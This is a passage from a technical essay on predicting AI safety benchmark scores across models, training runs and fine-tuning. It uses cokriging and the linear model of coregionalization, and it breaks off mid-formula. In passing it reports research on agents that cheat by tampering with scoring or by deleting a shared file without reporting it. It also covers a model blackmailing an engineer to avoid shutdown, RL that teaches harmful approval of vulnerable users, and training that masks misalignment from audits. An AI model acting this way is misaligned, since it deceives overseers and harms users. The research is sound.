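If all four tests rank the twelve models identically, the totals are 4, 8, 12, ..., 48, and W is 1. If each model's high and low ranks cancel out so that every total is 26, W is 0. For four unrelated tests, W averages 0.25.

Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of random rankings would agree at least this well. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, where $m$ is the number of tests. Here it is −0.2, and the lowest possible average for four tests is −0.33.

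Twelve models are enough to rule out broad agreement among the tests. If every pair of tests had a true correlation of 0.5, the average correlation would be as low as −0.2 in fewer than one in a thousand groups of twelve independent models. A developer therefore can't treat the four tests as measurements of a single quality, agent safety.

But with only twelve models, the correlation between any particular pair of benchmarks is very uncertain. An observed correlation of zero has an interval from −0.57 to +0.57. Cokriging also needs the correlation for each pair, and a pair can be correlated strongly enough to be useful even when the average is low. For example, W would still be 0.10 if InjecAgent and AgentDojo had a correlation of 0.6 and the other five pairs averaged −0.36.

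### Differences within one developer's models

If other benchmarks predict the target test poorly, a forecaster might rely more on the target test's results for related models. The linear model of coregionalization (LMC) does this through its family kernel, which works well only if models from the same developer behave alike.

Recent results on cheating suggest that they often don't. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each of 20 models' average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The table adds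 three rates, for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Claude models, from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
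| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A forecaster who assumed that all Google models behave alike would have used Gemini 3.8 Flash to predict a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 4 Neon, nearly eight times the actual rate. The individual rates are imprecise, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that much noise can't explain the gap between the two Gemini models. For the two GPT-6.2 models, either one's rate would have been a good prediction of the other's.

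A developer's ranking also changes from test to test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, although the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

#### How alike are relatives?

An LMC with a component specific to each model allows models from the same family to score differently. The correlation between two such models' scores on a benchmark is then the family's share of that benchmark's variance. We can estimate this share roughly from the scores that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models, by comparing the variance within developers to the variance between them. The models come from eight developers, only four of which have more than one model in the set.

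| Benchmark | Correlation between relatives, all 18 models | Without Meta's three Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| InjecAgent | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| AgentHarm | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The Llama models, which had low scores on both R-Judge and InjecAgent, account for nearly all of the large apparent effect of model family on those two benchmarks. Without the Llama models, family matters most for AgentHarm. Eight developers are too few to estimate these effects well.

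Suppose a forecaster uses the first column to predict scores for Llama 3.3 70B from the two Llama 3.1 models. On InjecAgent, the prediction is 0.41, which is much closer to the actual score of 0.31 than the average of 0.72 is. On AgentHarm, the older models scored 0.89 and 0.78, so the prediction is 0.72. The actual score was 0.39, so the average of 0.56 would have been a better guess. This test favors the forecaster because the correlations were calculated partly from Llama 3.3 70B's own scores.

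Using related results makes a prediction worse than ignoring them when the assumed correlation is more than twice the true one, and the same is true of a proxy.

The intrinsic coregionalization model is a poor choice here because it gives every benchmark the same family share.

#### When families follow different rules

Even the full LMC applies the same relationships between benchmarks to every model family. Results from Wang and colleagues' larger group of models suggest that these relationships may differ between families. Among eight OpenAI models, those with more knowledge tended to be safer in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, with a correlation of +0.59. Among five Qwen models the correlation was −0.90, and among four Mistral models it was −1.00. If these differences are real, a single slope would not fit all three developers' models.

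A perfect match or exact reversal between two rankings of four models may be due to chance, because unrelated rankings produce one or the other one time in twelve. There is far too little data to fit a linear model of coregionalization with a separate single-model matrix for each developer, so a shared matrix is still the practical choice. However, its error estimates will be too small for a developer whose models follow a different pattern.

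There is better evidence that developers differ in average safety. Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge and compared seven developers that each had at least three models. After a correction for the number of groups, the developer accounted for about 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance and 34% in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. A family kernel should therefore help predict results on some safety tests, particularly those for jailbreaks.

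Multiplying the family kernel by a release-date kernel would separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from the Gemini 4 models, whose cheating rates all lie between 8.0% and 19.5%. It would do less to separate Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, whose rates differ by more than a factor of three despite their similar names. Developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal between neighbouring versions, so the kernel also needs a large component specific to each model. A predecessor's result then moves the prediction only part of the way from the average towards that result, and the prediction interval stays wide.

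## Repeated training runs of the same model

Two versions of a model can differ in safety because their developer changed something or because of chance. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and a number called the seed normally sets both. A developer who trains the same design again with a new seed gets a different model. If its safety scores also differ, scores from the first run can only partly predict them.

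*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences on 150 small language models. The models were built from DataDecide, a collection that includes one-billion-parameter base models trained on 25 data recipes, or ways of selecting, filtering and mixing the pretraining text. Each recipe has three pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models twice to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

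### Do two models fail on the same prompts?

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. An AI judge called WildGuard decided whether each answer was a refusal, and the share of answers that weren't refusals is the model's failure rate on that prompt. A single answer per prompt would be too noisy. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models switched between refusing and complying on 12–24% of prompts when only the sampling seed changed.

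Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between two models' failure rates over all the prompts. Even 20 answers leave some noise, which lowers the correlation, so they corrected for it with

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the observed correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities. To estimate a model's reliability, they split its answers into two sets of ten and correlated the failure rates from the two sets. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability of all 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$. For example, an observed correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945 give a corrected correlation of 0.984.

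| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run, but not the post-training seed | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues had predicted.

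Even unrelated models have a high correlation because some prompts are easy for all of them to refuse and others are hard. On the 1,212 prompts that combine a standard attack template with a harmful request, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The three correlations then fell to 0.95, 0.42 and 0.37. The most successful of the 91 templates was the same for 67% of pairs of models from one pretraining run, but for only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The best attack on one model may therefore not be the best on a retrained version.

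WildGuard makes many mistakes on these prompts, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. It gives an average failure rate of 53%, which falls to 28% after a correction based on human labels. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing WildGuard's decisions. Without the noise correction, the correlation between models from the same run was higher than between models from different runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using WildGuard's. Using WildGuard may inflate the difference, but it doesn't explain all of it.

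### The same seed gives a different model

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the data were identical. After the same post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. This is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for copies of one run.

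Repeated runs probably differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a short test with three identical runs, the weights differed after the first training step. The first full rerun ended with weights 94% as far from the original run's as those of a run with a different seed.

Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found something similar for the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Across repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Any small disturbance seems to produce most of the variation between runs.

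In cokriging, a training-run kernel should therefore equal 1 only for two models that descend from the same trained weights. Models trained separately with the same data, settings and seed still count as separate runs.

### Variation in the average score

A developer usually publishes one failure rate for a whole benchmark, and this average behaves differently from the pattern across prompts. Chang and colleagues divided the variance of the models' average failure rates into three parts:

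| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed within a run | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe has the largest estimated share here, although it hardly affected which prompts a model failed on. Both results can be true because the correlation between two models is not affected by a difference in their averages.

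The intervals are too wide to say which share is really the largest. The estimates also change with the judge and the prompts:

| Prompts and judge | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard as judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

By WildGuard's labels, the standard deviations for jailbreaks are 3.5 points between data recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Randomness in pretraining and post-training together therefore adds a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If we treat the 3,212 prompts as a random sample, the standard error of a model's average is about 0.6 points. A benchmark's error bar can thus be accurate for the tested model but far too narrow for a retrained version. *Thinking in a Low-Resource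 Language* (2026) reports the same problem on a smaller scale, with fine-tuning seeds adding about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

This variation can reverse comparisons. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite ranking from the one based on all six models per recipe 23% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe instead of one would reduce the standard error of a recipe's average from 3.4 points to 2.0. Post-training a single base model four times would reduce it only to 2.9, because all four copies share the effects of the same pretraining run.

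### Three scales of a linear model of coregionalization

These parts translate directly into the LMC, with one coregionalization matrix for each source of variation:

$$K(x, x') = B_{\text{data}}\,k_{\text{data}}(x,x') + B_{\text{run}}\,k_{\text{run}}(x,x') + B_{\text{post}}\,k_{\text{post}}(x,x').$$

The first kernel equals 1 for two models with the same data recipe, the second equals 1 for two models from the same pretraining run, and the third equals 1 only when a model is compared with itself. If we scale the total variance to 1, the diagonal entries of the three matrices for average failure on jailbreaks are 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19.

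As with model families, the correlation between two relatives' scores is the share of the variance they have in common. It is 0.81 (0.49 + 0.32) for two post-trained copies of one run and 0.49 for models from different runs on the same data. Suppose a tested model fails on 63% of the prompts by the judge's labels, ten points above the average. Its result leads to these predictions for an untested sister model:

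| Relation to the tested model | Correlation | Variance explained | Predicted failure rate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, new post-training seed | 0.81 | 66% (40–79%) | 61% | 2.9 points |
| Same data, new pretraining run | 0.49 | 24% (1–49%) | 58% | 4.3 points |
| Different data | 0 | 0% | 53% | 4.9 points |

The ranges in brackets come from the intervals for the variance shares. A tested copy of the same run clearly helps, but a model from another run on the same data may barely help. Results from two other runs would explain only about 32% of the variance.

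These figures apply only if the safety training data stay the same. Chang and colleagues took the three base models from one recipe and replaced the safety examples in their post-training with other public ones. The judged failure rate on jailbreaks fell from 49% to 25%, a drop of about five times the standard deviation across all 150 original models. Across prompts, models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of only 0.56, lower than that between two unrelated runs with the same safety data.

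Most of this drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.82 on jailbreaks from HarmBench. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement data did not, which probably explains the difference. An LMC for real developers would need a further scale for the safety data, but two datasets are too few to estimate its variance.

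### Two kinds of correlation

The correlation of 0.984 does not mean that one safety benchmark predicts another. It compares two models over many prompts, which are two rows of a table. Cokriging from proxies needs the correlation between two benchmarks over many models, which are two columns. In this invented example, each test has two prompts and the entries are failure rates in percent:

| Model | Test A, prompt 1 | Test A, prompt 2 | Test B, prompt 1 | Test B, prompt 2 | Average on A | Average on B |
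|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Y | 12 | 52 | 28 | 88 | 32 | 58 |
| Z | 14 | 54 | 26 | 86 | 34 | 56 |

Every pair of models has a correlation of at least 0.99 over the four prompts, because the same prompts are hard for all three. But the correlation between the two tests' averages across the models is −1. Swapping X's and Z's results on test B would change it to +1 and still leave the correlations between models at 0.99 or higher, so neither kind of correlation can be calculated from the other.

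The variance shares aren't enough to predict one benchmark from another either. That prediction depends on the off-diagonal entries of the three coregionalization matrices, and the shares give only the diagonal entries, for one set of prompts at a time.

#### Correlations between sets of prompts

Chang and colleagues report only one correlation across models between different tests. The judged failure rate on jailbreaks correlated with the average of ten capability benchmarks at −0.41 across the 25 data recipes and −0.34 across the 75 base models. More capable models were somewhat harder to jailbreak, but capability would explain only 12–17% of the variance in failure rate. With only 25 recipes, the 95% confidence interval around −0.41 is wide, from about −0.69 to −0.02.

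They also list average non-refusal rates on three sets of prompts for twelve models trained with one data recipe, from three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each. These rates are enough for a rough calculation of the missing correlations. The last column below is calculated after subtracting each pretraining run's average, so it reflects only differences between post-training seeds.

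| Sets of prompts | Correlation over all 12 models | Correlation within a pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests and harmless requests | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless requests | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The first row shows the familiar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but it is much stronger here than in the collections of models from many developers. These runs use the same data and safety training, so perhaps they differ mainly in how strict each model happens to become.

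The third row shows why separate scales could help a forecaster. The three runs averaged 61%, 72% and 68% on harmless requests, but all averaged between 48% and 50% on jailbreaks. Differences between runs on harmless requests are therefore little help in predicting jailbreak results, and they weaken the overall correlation. Within a run, the models that answered more harmless requests also tended to fail on more jailbreaks. A developer who had already tested one copy of the run on both sets could better predict a new copy's jailbreak score from its score on harmless requests.

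With only twelve models, the interval around 0.40 extends from −0.23 to 0.79, and the interval around 0.70 extends from 0.13 to 0.92. Three runs are too few to estimate the off-diagonal entries of $B_{\text{run}}$, and a single data recipe gives no information about the off-diagonal entries of $B_{\text{data}}$.

The data that Chang and colleagues released include the judge's decision for every prompt and the source of each prompt. The sources include HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, so anyone could calculate each model's score on each benchmark and estimate the correlations separately at all three scales. That would show, for example, whether the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also holds among retrained versions of one model.

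The 75 pairs of post-trained copies would be enough to estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.23 either way, whereas the 25 recipes would leave an uncertainty of at least 0.4. The data would still be limited, because every prompt set measures refusal with the same judge and none tests truthfulness or agent behaviour.

### From small models to frontier models

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one data recipe with smaller models. They had expected the effect of the pretraining run to shrink steadily as models grew.

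| Parameters | Correlation, same run | Correlation, different run on the same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The difference was smaller at one billion parameters but did not fall steadily with model size. Sizes are also hard to compare, because the smallest models failed on 78% of the prompts and so had less room to differ. Three sizes are a poor basis for extrapolating to frontier models, which are far larger.

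Three other papers on small models report mixed results, and none of them measured safety. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds, even when only the starting weights changed, although HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. The other two papers studied a short first stage of training on artificial data. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that this stage sometimes helped and sometimes hurt models with identical setups, at both its smallest and its larger model sizes. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the overall effect was consistent in direction and size across three seeds at three billion parameters, but one measure got worse with one of the seeds.

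Frontier models also differ in ways that could change the variance shares. Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which could either add variation between runs or make runs behave more alike. If a frontier model fails on only 1% of prompts, its failure rate can't fall by three points, so its average score may vary much less between runs, though it could still fail on different prompts after retraining.

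Direct evidence is lacking mainly because repeated training runs take so much compute. Chang and colleagues cite a study whose ten pretraining runs at seven billion parameters took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Repeating only the post-training takes much less. For their own one-billion-parameter models, post-training took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 745 for pretraining. A developer could therefore measure the variation from post-training seeds by repeating post-training on its own models. The resulting copies are also the sister models whose scores are easiest to predict.

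## Safety scores before and after further training

A model's safety scores vary by chance between repeated training runs, and they can also change when the model is trained further. Developers put a pretrained model through several more training stages before release, and customers may then fine-tune it, training it a little more on their own data. A forecaster with scores from before further training needs to know whether those scores still describe the model, and whether its new score on one test still predicts its new score on another.

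### Stages of one model's training

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2, on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The model has two main versions, Instruct and Think, the second of which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each version has a checkpoint from each of three training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

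| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, preference optimization | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, preference optimization | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

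The other five checkpoints come from experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Their rates range from 10.3% to 55.7% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.9% to 59.3% on AILuminate.

Across all twelve checkpoints, the SORRY-Bench and AILuminate scores have a correlation of 0.98. A straight line fitted to them predicts AILuminate from SORRY-Bench with a typical error of about 3 points. That error is small compared with the gap between the base model and the finished models, but about as large as many of the differences between stages.

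The Instruct version's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, a rise of nearly five standard errors, but its rate on SORRY-Bench rose by only 0.9 points. When Latif and colleagues ran the earlier checkpoint a second time, it scored 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, the same as the final one. A tester who ran only SORRY-Bench after each stage would have missed the increase on AILuminate.

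The choice of judge seems to be part of the problem. These rates come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which graded both benchmarks. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts more answers as compliance, gave the two Instruct checkpoints compliance rates of 14.2% and 24.1%. So the models' answers to SORRY-Bench had changed, even though Haiku's scores hardly did.

A score can also change without any training. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off, and turning it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested. At 1.7 billion parameters, for example, the rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. A score matrix therefore needs a separate row for each mode.

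### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which scores on WildChat and StrongREJECT both improved after safety training, then lost most of that gain after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. This shared pattern is encouraging for predicting one score from the other, though it comes from one model at three points in time.

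In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and gave them harmful requests from four benchmark sets. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests with clearly harmful intent. Llama Guard 3 graded the answers on both sets, so a change of judge can't explain the opposite results.

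The harmfulness rates on the different sets mostly fell together as fine-tuning went on, but the fine-tuned model was more harmful than the original on some sets and less harmful on others. For two sets that differed in this way, a forecaster who relied on their positive correlation in the later stages of fine-tuning would have predicted the wrong sign for the overall change.

Some of the scores don't measure safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, and the model's harmfulness rate rose from 27% to 49%. After training on yes-or-no reading questions, the same model's rate fell to 5%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether the answers are coherent as well, and a forecaster should do so before entering a fine-tuned model's score in the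 matrix.

Fine-tuned models may be harder to rank in general. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under several combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The three models whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions.

Chance also affects safety scores after fine-tuning, as it did with pretraining seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench's requests under one seed and 82% under another, with identical data and settings. Part of the gap comes from randomness in the answers, since these models didn't always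 give their most likely response.

Every combination of model and data in Fraser and colleagues' study was more harmful after training than the original model, whereas many in the newer study were safer. The two studies used different models, training settings and main judges, so it is hard to say why their results differ. For now, I wouldn't expect a forecaster to predict even whether a new combination will be safer or more harmful without running some of the test.

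### Safety and helpfulness in agents

Further training doesn't always undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models on tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. An AI evaluator scores each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. Most tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, for example by raising a patient's dose without checking what the new dose should be. When Plaut trained the models for safety and then for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gain remained.

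Plaut compared each trained version's safety and helpfulness scores with those of the model it started from. Versions that became safer also became less helpful, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 (a correlation of −0.88).

Among models that Plaut had not trained, safety and helpfulness are instead positively correlated. Plaut lists one evaluator's scores for 19 open-weight entries, which cover 13 models, some of which appear in two modes or in compressed form. The correlation across these entries is +0.88. Adding nine OpenAI models lowers it to +0.39.

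These real scores show the same reversal as the invented example with two scales. More capable agents tend to be both more helpful and more careful, so a forecaster comparing developers' models would find a positive slope. If a developer then trained one of those models to be more helpful, the forecaster would use that slope to predict a gain in safety, but Plaut's results suggest a loss. As in that example, the forecaster would need separate coregionalization matrices for starting models and trained versions. The evidence comes from one benchmark and four fairly small models, and using the same evaluator for both scores may have strengthened the positive correlation.

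### Training that rewards pleasing the user

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) is the most direct test of whether safety scores predict a model's behaviour after further training. The researchers trained eleven chat models using reinforcement learning that could reward harmful behaviour, then checked whether each model's existing safety scores predicted how much harmful behaviour it learned. The models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and five are from the Qwen family.

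An AI judge played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10, and this rating was the reward. Half the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they preferred answers that were bad for them. There were three training environments:

- In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapy chatbot for people with existing problems, such as heavy drinking. Notes in the prompt describe the gameable users as easily persuaded.
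- In Action Advice, a general chatbot advises people who are thinking of starting something harmful, such as smoking to stay thin. The model has to infer from the wording that a user wants approval.
- In Political QA, users ask about politics, and the gameable ones want the model to agree with them.

A second AI judge scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or endorsed the user's politics. Eshuijs and colleagues subtracted the average score for ordinary users from the average for gameable ones and recorded the largest gap during training, repeating each run with three seeds. The gap measures selective harm, so a model that gave everyone equally bad advice would score zero. On 150 answers, the second judge's rankings agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

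The table gives rank correlations between the models' earlier scores and this gap. A higher safety score means a safer model, so a useful safety benchmark should have a strong negative correlation with the gap.

| Score before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
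| DiscrimEval (discrimination in decisions) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Jailbreak resistance | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Two of the other four safety benchmarks measured stereotypes, one measured unethical choices in text games, and one measured calibration. Their correlations all fell between -0.44 and 0.44.

Seven safety benchmarks in three environments give 21 correlations. About one should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and three did. Two of the three are for DiscrimEval, whose correlations had opposite signs in the two environments and which followed nearly the same pattern as capability. Only the correlation for sycophancy in Action Advice, −0.87, remains significant after correction for the number of tests. If the eleven models are independent, its confidence interval runs from −0.97 to −0.57.

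Capability may partly explain even this result, since it predicted harm in Action Advice slightly better than sycophancy did. In the larger collection of chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, sycophancy scores had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. If the same is true of these eleven models, the correlation between sycophancy and harm is −0.83 after adjusting for capability. If sycophancy's correlation with capability is −0.85 instead, the adjusted correlation is only −0.46.

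The figures for Political QA are less trustworthy than the others because they probably contain an error. The paper recalculates the main correlations with one model left out at a time, and in this environment every recalculated value for capability and size is well below the one for all eleven models. Normally, some of the recalculated values should be above the original and some below.

The change of sign for capability is too large to attribute to chance. A forecaster who applied the +0.90 correlation from Action Advice to Therapy Talk would expect an error variance of 0.19. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, the actual error variance would be 2.94, nearly three times that of guessing the average.

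Eshuijs and colleagues traced the cause of the reversal by changing Action Advice one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and harm. When they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem better at picking up cues in the prompt. They become careful when the prompt includes an explicit statement that the user is vulnerable, but learn to give approval when it contains only subtle signs that the user wants it.

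Running the target test before training wouldn't have helped much either. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a gap of zero. The two larger models stayed fairly safe, but the 4-billion model suddenly got worse halfway through and finished with a larger gap than two even smaller models. Safety training mattered, since two base models without it learned as much harm as the smallest chat models. But none of the scores taken beforehand measured how well that protection would survive further training.

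A linear model of coregionalization would therefore also need a scale for this later training, but a developer with a new environment has no results to estimate it from.

### Training on the proxy

In all these cases, the later training had a purpose other than raising the proxy score. Developers can also train on the proxy itself, or on cases very similar to it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a less direct kind of safety training at Anthropic.

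The test put Claude in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over three scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. Using example answers that explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

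These gains didn't carry over to separate automated audits, which test for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

The alternative was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These examples look quite unlike the test, because the AI has no dilemma of its own and takes no actions. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of one) led to as good a result on the test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and produced the model with the best overall result on the audits. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential, since the rate on the test was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

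A simple model explains why the two kinds of training have such different effects on a forecast. Suppose the standardized scores on the proxy and the target are

$$z_A = \lambda g + e_A, \qquad z_T = \lambda g + e_T,$$

where $g$ is a disposition that affects both tests, and $e_A$ and $e_T$ are independent parts that affect only one. The correlation between the tests is then $r = \lambda^2$. Let it be 0.89, as between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

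Training on cases like the proxy's raises $e_A$. This shifts the proxy's average but not the target's, causing the large errors described earlier. If training on reasons and principles works as intended, it raises $g$, so both averages rise together and the prediction stays nearly as accurate as before.

The correlation changes as well if developers do different amounts of each kind of training. Let $v$ be the extra variance that uneven training on the proxy adds to $e_A$. The covariance with the target stays at $r$, so the slope falls to

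$$\frac{r}{1+v}.$$

If such training doubles the variance of the proxy scores, then $v = 1$ and the slope halves, which is the break-even point. If developers instead differ in how much they train the shared disposition, and this doubles the variance of $g$, the correlation rises from 0.89 to 0.94.

Anthropic's results fit this picture but don't prove it. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's principles. Across these models, knowledge of the principles was highly correlated with answers to open questions about values and with behaviour in the blackmail test. However, the models had received different amounts of this training, which could have moved all three scores together. Later reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the principles but not their answers to the open questions, so part of the correlation did not hold after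 one more stage of training.

Training on several proxies makes the problem harder to notice. Latif and colleagues made a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer with only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. On new prompts, the unsafe rate fell from 8.3% to 4.6% for AILuminate and from 22.6% to 15.3% for SORRY-Bench. The two proxies still agree, so a forecaster who compares them would find nothing wrong. Their agreement is weak evidence about a third benchmark, because both supplied training prompts and the same AI judge graded the training and the test.

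A forecaster therefore needs to know what a developer trained on, which can't be inferred from scores alone. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only models it released after training on cases like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A forecaster should treat the blackmail results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as missing from the score matrix. Few developers publish enough about their training data for forecasters to make the same correction for their models.

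## Using cheap tests in place of costly ones

Forecasters often have scores only from quick tests when the safety decision depends on a slow one, even if they know how the developer trained the model. Engineers have a version of cokriging for this situation. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few runs of a detailed simulation with many runs of faster approximations to predict the detailed one's output. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator.

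### A scale factor and a correction

Applied to AI models, their formula is

$$\text{costly}(x) = \rho\,\text{cheap}(x) + \delta(x).$$

Here $x$ is an AI model, and $\rho$ is a scale factor that converts scores on the cheap test into scores on the costly one. The correction $\delta(x)$ is the part of the model's costly-test score that the scaled cheap-test score leaves out. It is independent of the cheap-test score and has its own mean, variance and kernel.

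Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, describes this as a particular case of cokriging. It is also a linear model of coregionalization with two matrices. If the cheap score has variance 1 and the correction has variance $\sigma_\delta^2$, they are

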